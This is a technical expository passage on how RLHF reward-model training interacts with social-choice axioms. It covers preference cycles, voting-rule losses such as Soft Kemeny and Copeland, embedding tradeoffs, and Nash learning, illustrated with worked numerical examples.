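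When scores are unrestricted and all pairs are equally common, logistic training satisfies the first axiom, because a response that every annotator prefers to another has the higher win rate. It fails the second, as the A, B, C example shows. Ge and colleagues prove that linear reward models, which score a response by a weighted sum of its features, can fail both under essentially any convex pairwise loss.

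The proof uses three responses and a near copy of each. X has features (2, 1), Y has (1, 1) and Z has (0, 0), and the copies X′, Y′ and Z′ have (1.9, 1), (0.9, 1) and (−0.1, 0.05). Suppose 60% of annotators rank them X, X′, Y, Y′, Z′, Z and 40% rank them Z′, Z, Y′, Y, X′, X. Everyone prefers Z′ to Z, but logistic training assigns the two features weights of about 0.22 and 0.09, so Z′ scores about 0.02 below Z. The disputed comparisons mostly determine the weights, because Z and Z′ have such similar features that their comparison has little effect.

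One fix is to replace each pair's comparisons with a single one in the majority's direction. Ge and colleagues prove that this restores majority consistency. But for linear models, any rule that uses only majority directions can still violate a unanimous preference. Their method counts each response's majority wins, as in the Copeland rule, and fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the response with the most wins among those that a linear model can put there without contradicting a unanimous preference. This method is majority consistent, never violates a unanimous preference, and runs in polynomial time, but it requires the majority's choice on every pair.

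Later papers propose simpler fixes. Hollender and Kraiczy, in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), show that suitably reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can enforce both axioms. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) finds rewards by linear programming. Every solution of its stricter program satisfies both axioms and ranks a response first if it beats every other response in a pairwise majority vote.

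In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why standard training works in practice if it fails these axioms. They prove that it respects pairwise majorities under conditions they consider mild. According to a later paper's summary, the central condition is that only one person labels each comparison. The preferred response then gets 100% of the pair's labels, so win rates count majority wins.

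However, these are majorities among the collected labels, which may differ from the majorities among annotators. If one annotator, chosen at random and independently for each pair, labels the pairs in the A, B, C example, A wins both of its comparisons only 30% of the time, and the labels form a cycle 25% of the time. A reward model that treats many similar prompts alike would also pool their labels, which brings back the win-rate order.

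### How common are cycles?

No set of scores can agree with every majority preference if those preferences form a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under a probabilistic model of preferences, the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast.

If a large group of annotators ranks three responses at random, the chance that their majority preferences form a cycle is about 9%. A hundred responses contain 33 non-overlapping groups of three, so the chance that at least one of these groups forms a cycle is about 95%. Real annotators don't rank at random, though. When there is a cycle, no set of scores can match the majority on every pair, but if one response beats all the others, a reward model can still choose it.

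### Losses that follow other voting rules

An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, design losses that aim at particular voting rules. One rule is Kemeny's, which picks the order with the lowest pairwise disagreement. If Δ is the preferred response's score minus the other's, their Soft Kemeny loss is

1 / (1 + exp(Δ/τ))

Unlike the logistic loss, this loss levels off at 1 for badly ordered pairs. As the constant τ shrinks, the loss approaches a count of contradicted preferences. An and colleagues prove that the best model's order then approaches the Kemeny order, or the closest order to it that the model can represent. In the A, B, C example, the order A, B, C contradicts 0.90 preferences per annotator and B, A, C contradicts 1.00, so A comes first.

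The loss isn't convex. Calauzènes and colleagues proved that no convex loss is consistent for pairwise disagreement. Finding the Kemeny order is NP-hard, so gradient descent may not reach the minimum.

The second loss, Soft Copeland, rewards a correctly ordered pair by an amount that levels off as the score difference grows, and adds a penalty on large score differences. The proof of its correctness covers only one pair at a time, so the loss may not follow the Copeland rule for a whole list. When the reward becomes a step function, the loss without its penalty counts the annotator preferences that the scores contradict, so it has the same target as Soft Kemeny. The Copeland and Kemeny rules give the same order when the majority preferences contain no cycles or ties, but can differ otherwise.

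In simulations with five to nine items, Soft Kemeny came closer to the Kemeny order than logistic training did. When the comparisons mixed several hidden contexts, logistic training often missed an item that beat every other item by majority. Logistic training also did badly when a single set of utilities generated the preferences. If win rates rise with utility, the win-rate order and the Kemeny order are the same, so the gap in that case probably comes from sampling or optimization. An and colleagues did not test the losses on language models.

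### Can a reward model see too many differences?

A reward model turns a response into an embedding and then computes a score from it, so responses with the same embedding get the same score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that the excess logistic loss is the sum of two parts. One part comes from merging responses that annotators can tell apart. The other part comes from preferences among the remaining distinct responses that no single score can fit.

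Working this out for the A, B, C example, with every pair equally common, gives:

| What the model can distinguish | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three responses | 0 | 0.112 | B |
| A from the other two | 0.231 | 0 | A |
| Nothing | 0.234 | 0 | Three-way tie |

A model that can't distinguish B from C has twice the loss of one that can, but it ranks the majority's choice first and the other model doesn't. A richer embedding can therefore change which option ranks first, as well as the model's accuracy.

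Dong and colleagues measured both parts on simulated data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and comparisons of chatbot answers. As the embedding grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate size, so they conclude that the largest embedding may not be the best.

The theory doesn't fully support this conclusion. If a richer embedding contains everything in the simpler one, the model can ignore the extra information and give the same scores. With unlimited data and exact fitting, the richer embedding therefore can't raise the lowest total loss. In the paper's example, a three-way cycle with win rates of two thirds, the excess loss is 0.057 per comparison whether the model distinguishes all three responses or merges two of them. The minimum at intermediate sizes probably comes from limited data or imperfect fitting.

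### Alternatives to a single score

A model can compare two responses directly, like the pairwise classifiers described earlier, and predict the share of annotators who prefer the first. The developer can then choose a voting rule after training. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that these shares are enough to compute the win-rate and Copeland orders, but not, for example, which response the most people rank first. If half the annotators rank three responses B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B, every pair splits evenly. Every pair also splits evenly if half rank them A, B, C and half C, B, A, but the first choices are then A and C instead of B and C.

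Nash learning uses such a model to find a mix of responses that no other mix beats on average. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves the lowest possible distortion in the table above, regardless of which pairs the data contain. In the A, B, C example, it always gives A, which 45% of annotators ranked last. In the cycle with shares of 40%, 30% and 30%, it gives A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%.

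*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* objects that, if nothing holds the policy close to the original model, both methods choose one side every time, even when annotators are almost evenly split between two responses. It proposes instead giving each response a probability that reflects the share of annotators who rank it first. Comparisons don't always determine these shares, but they do here because everyone prefers B to C. C is therefore nobody's first choice, and A's share is the 55% who prefer it to B. With probabilities of 55% and 45%, however, users would get their favourite response 50.5% of the time, compared with 55% if the model always gave A.

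Pásztor and colleagues train a model to give a second answer that improves on its first. In tests with a small language model, a preference model scored the second answer higher 60.5% of the time. When users are split equally among three rankings that form a cycle, each new answer beats the previous one, so a user sees all three responses in three tries. Three random draws from the Nash mix include the user's favourite about 70% of the time.
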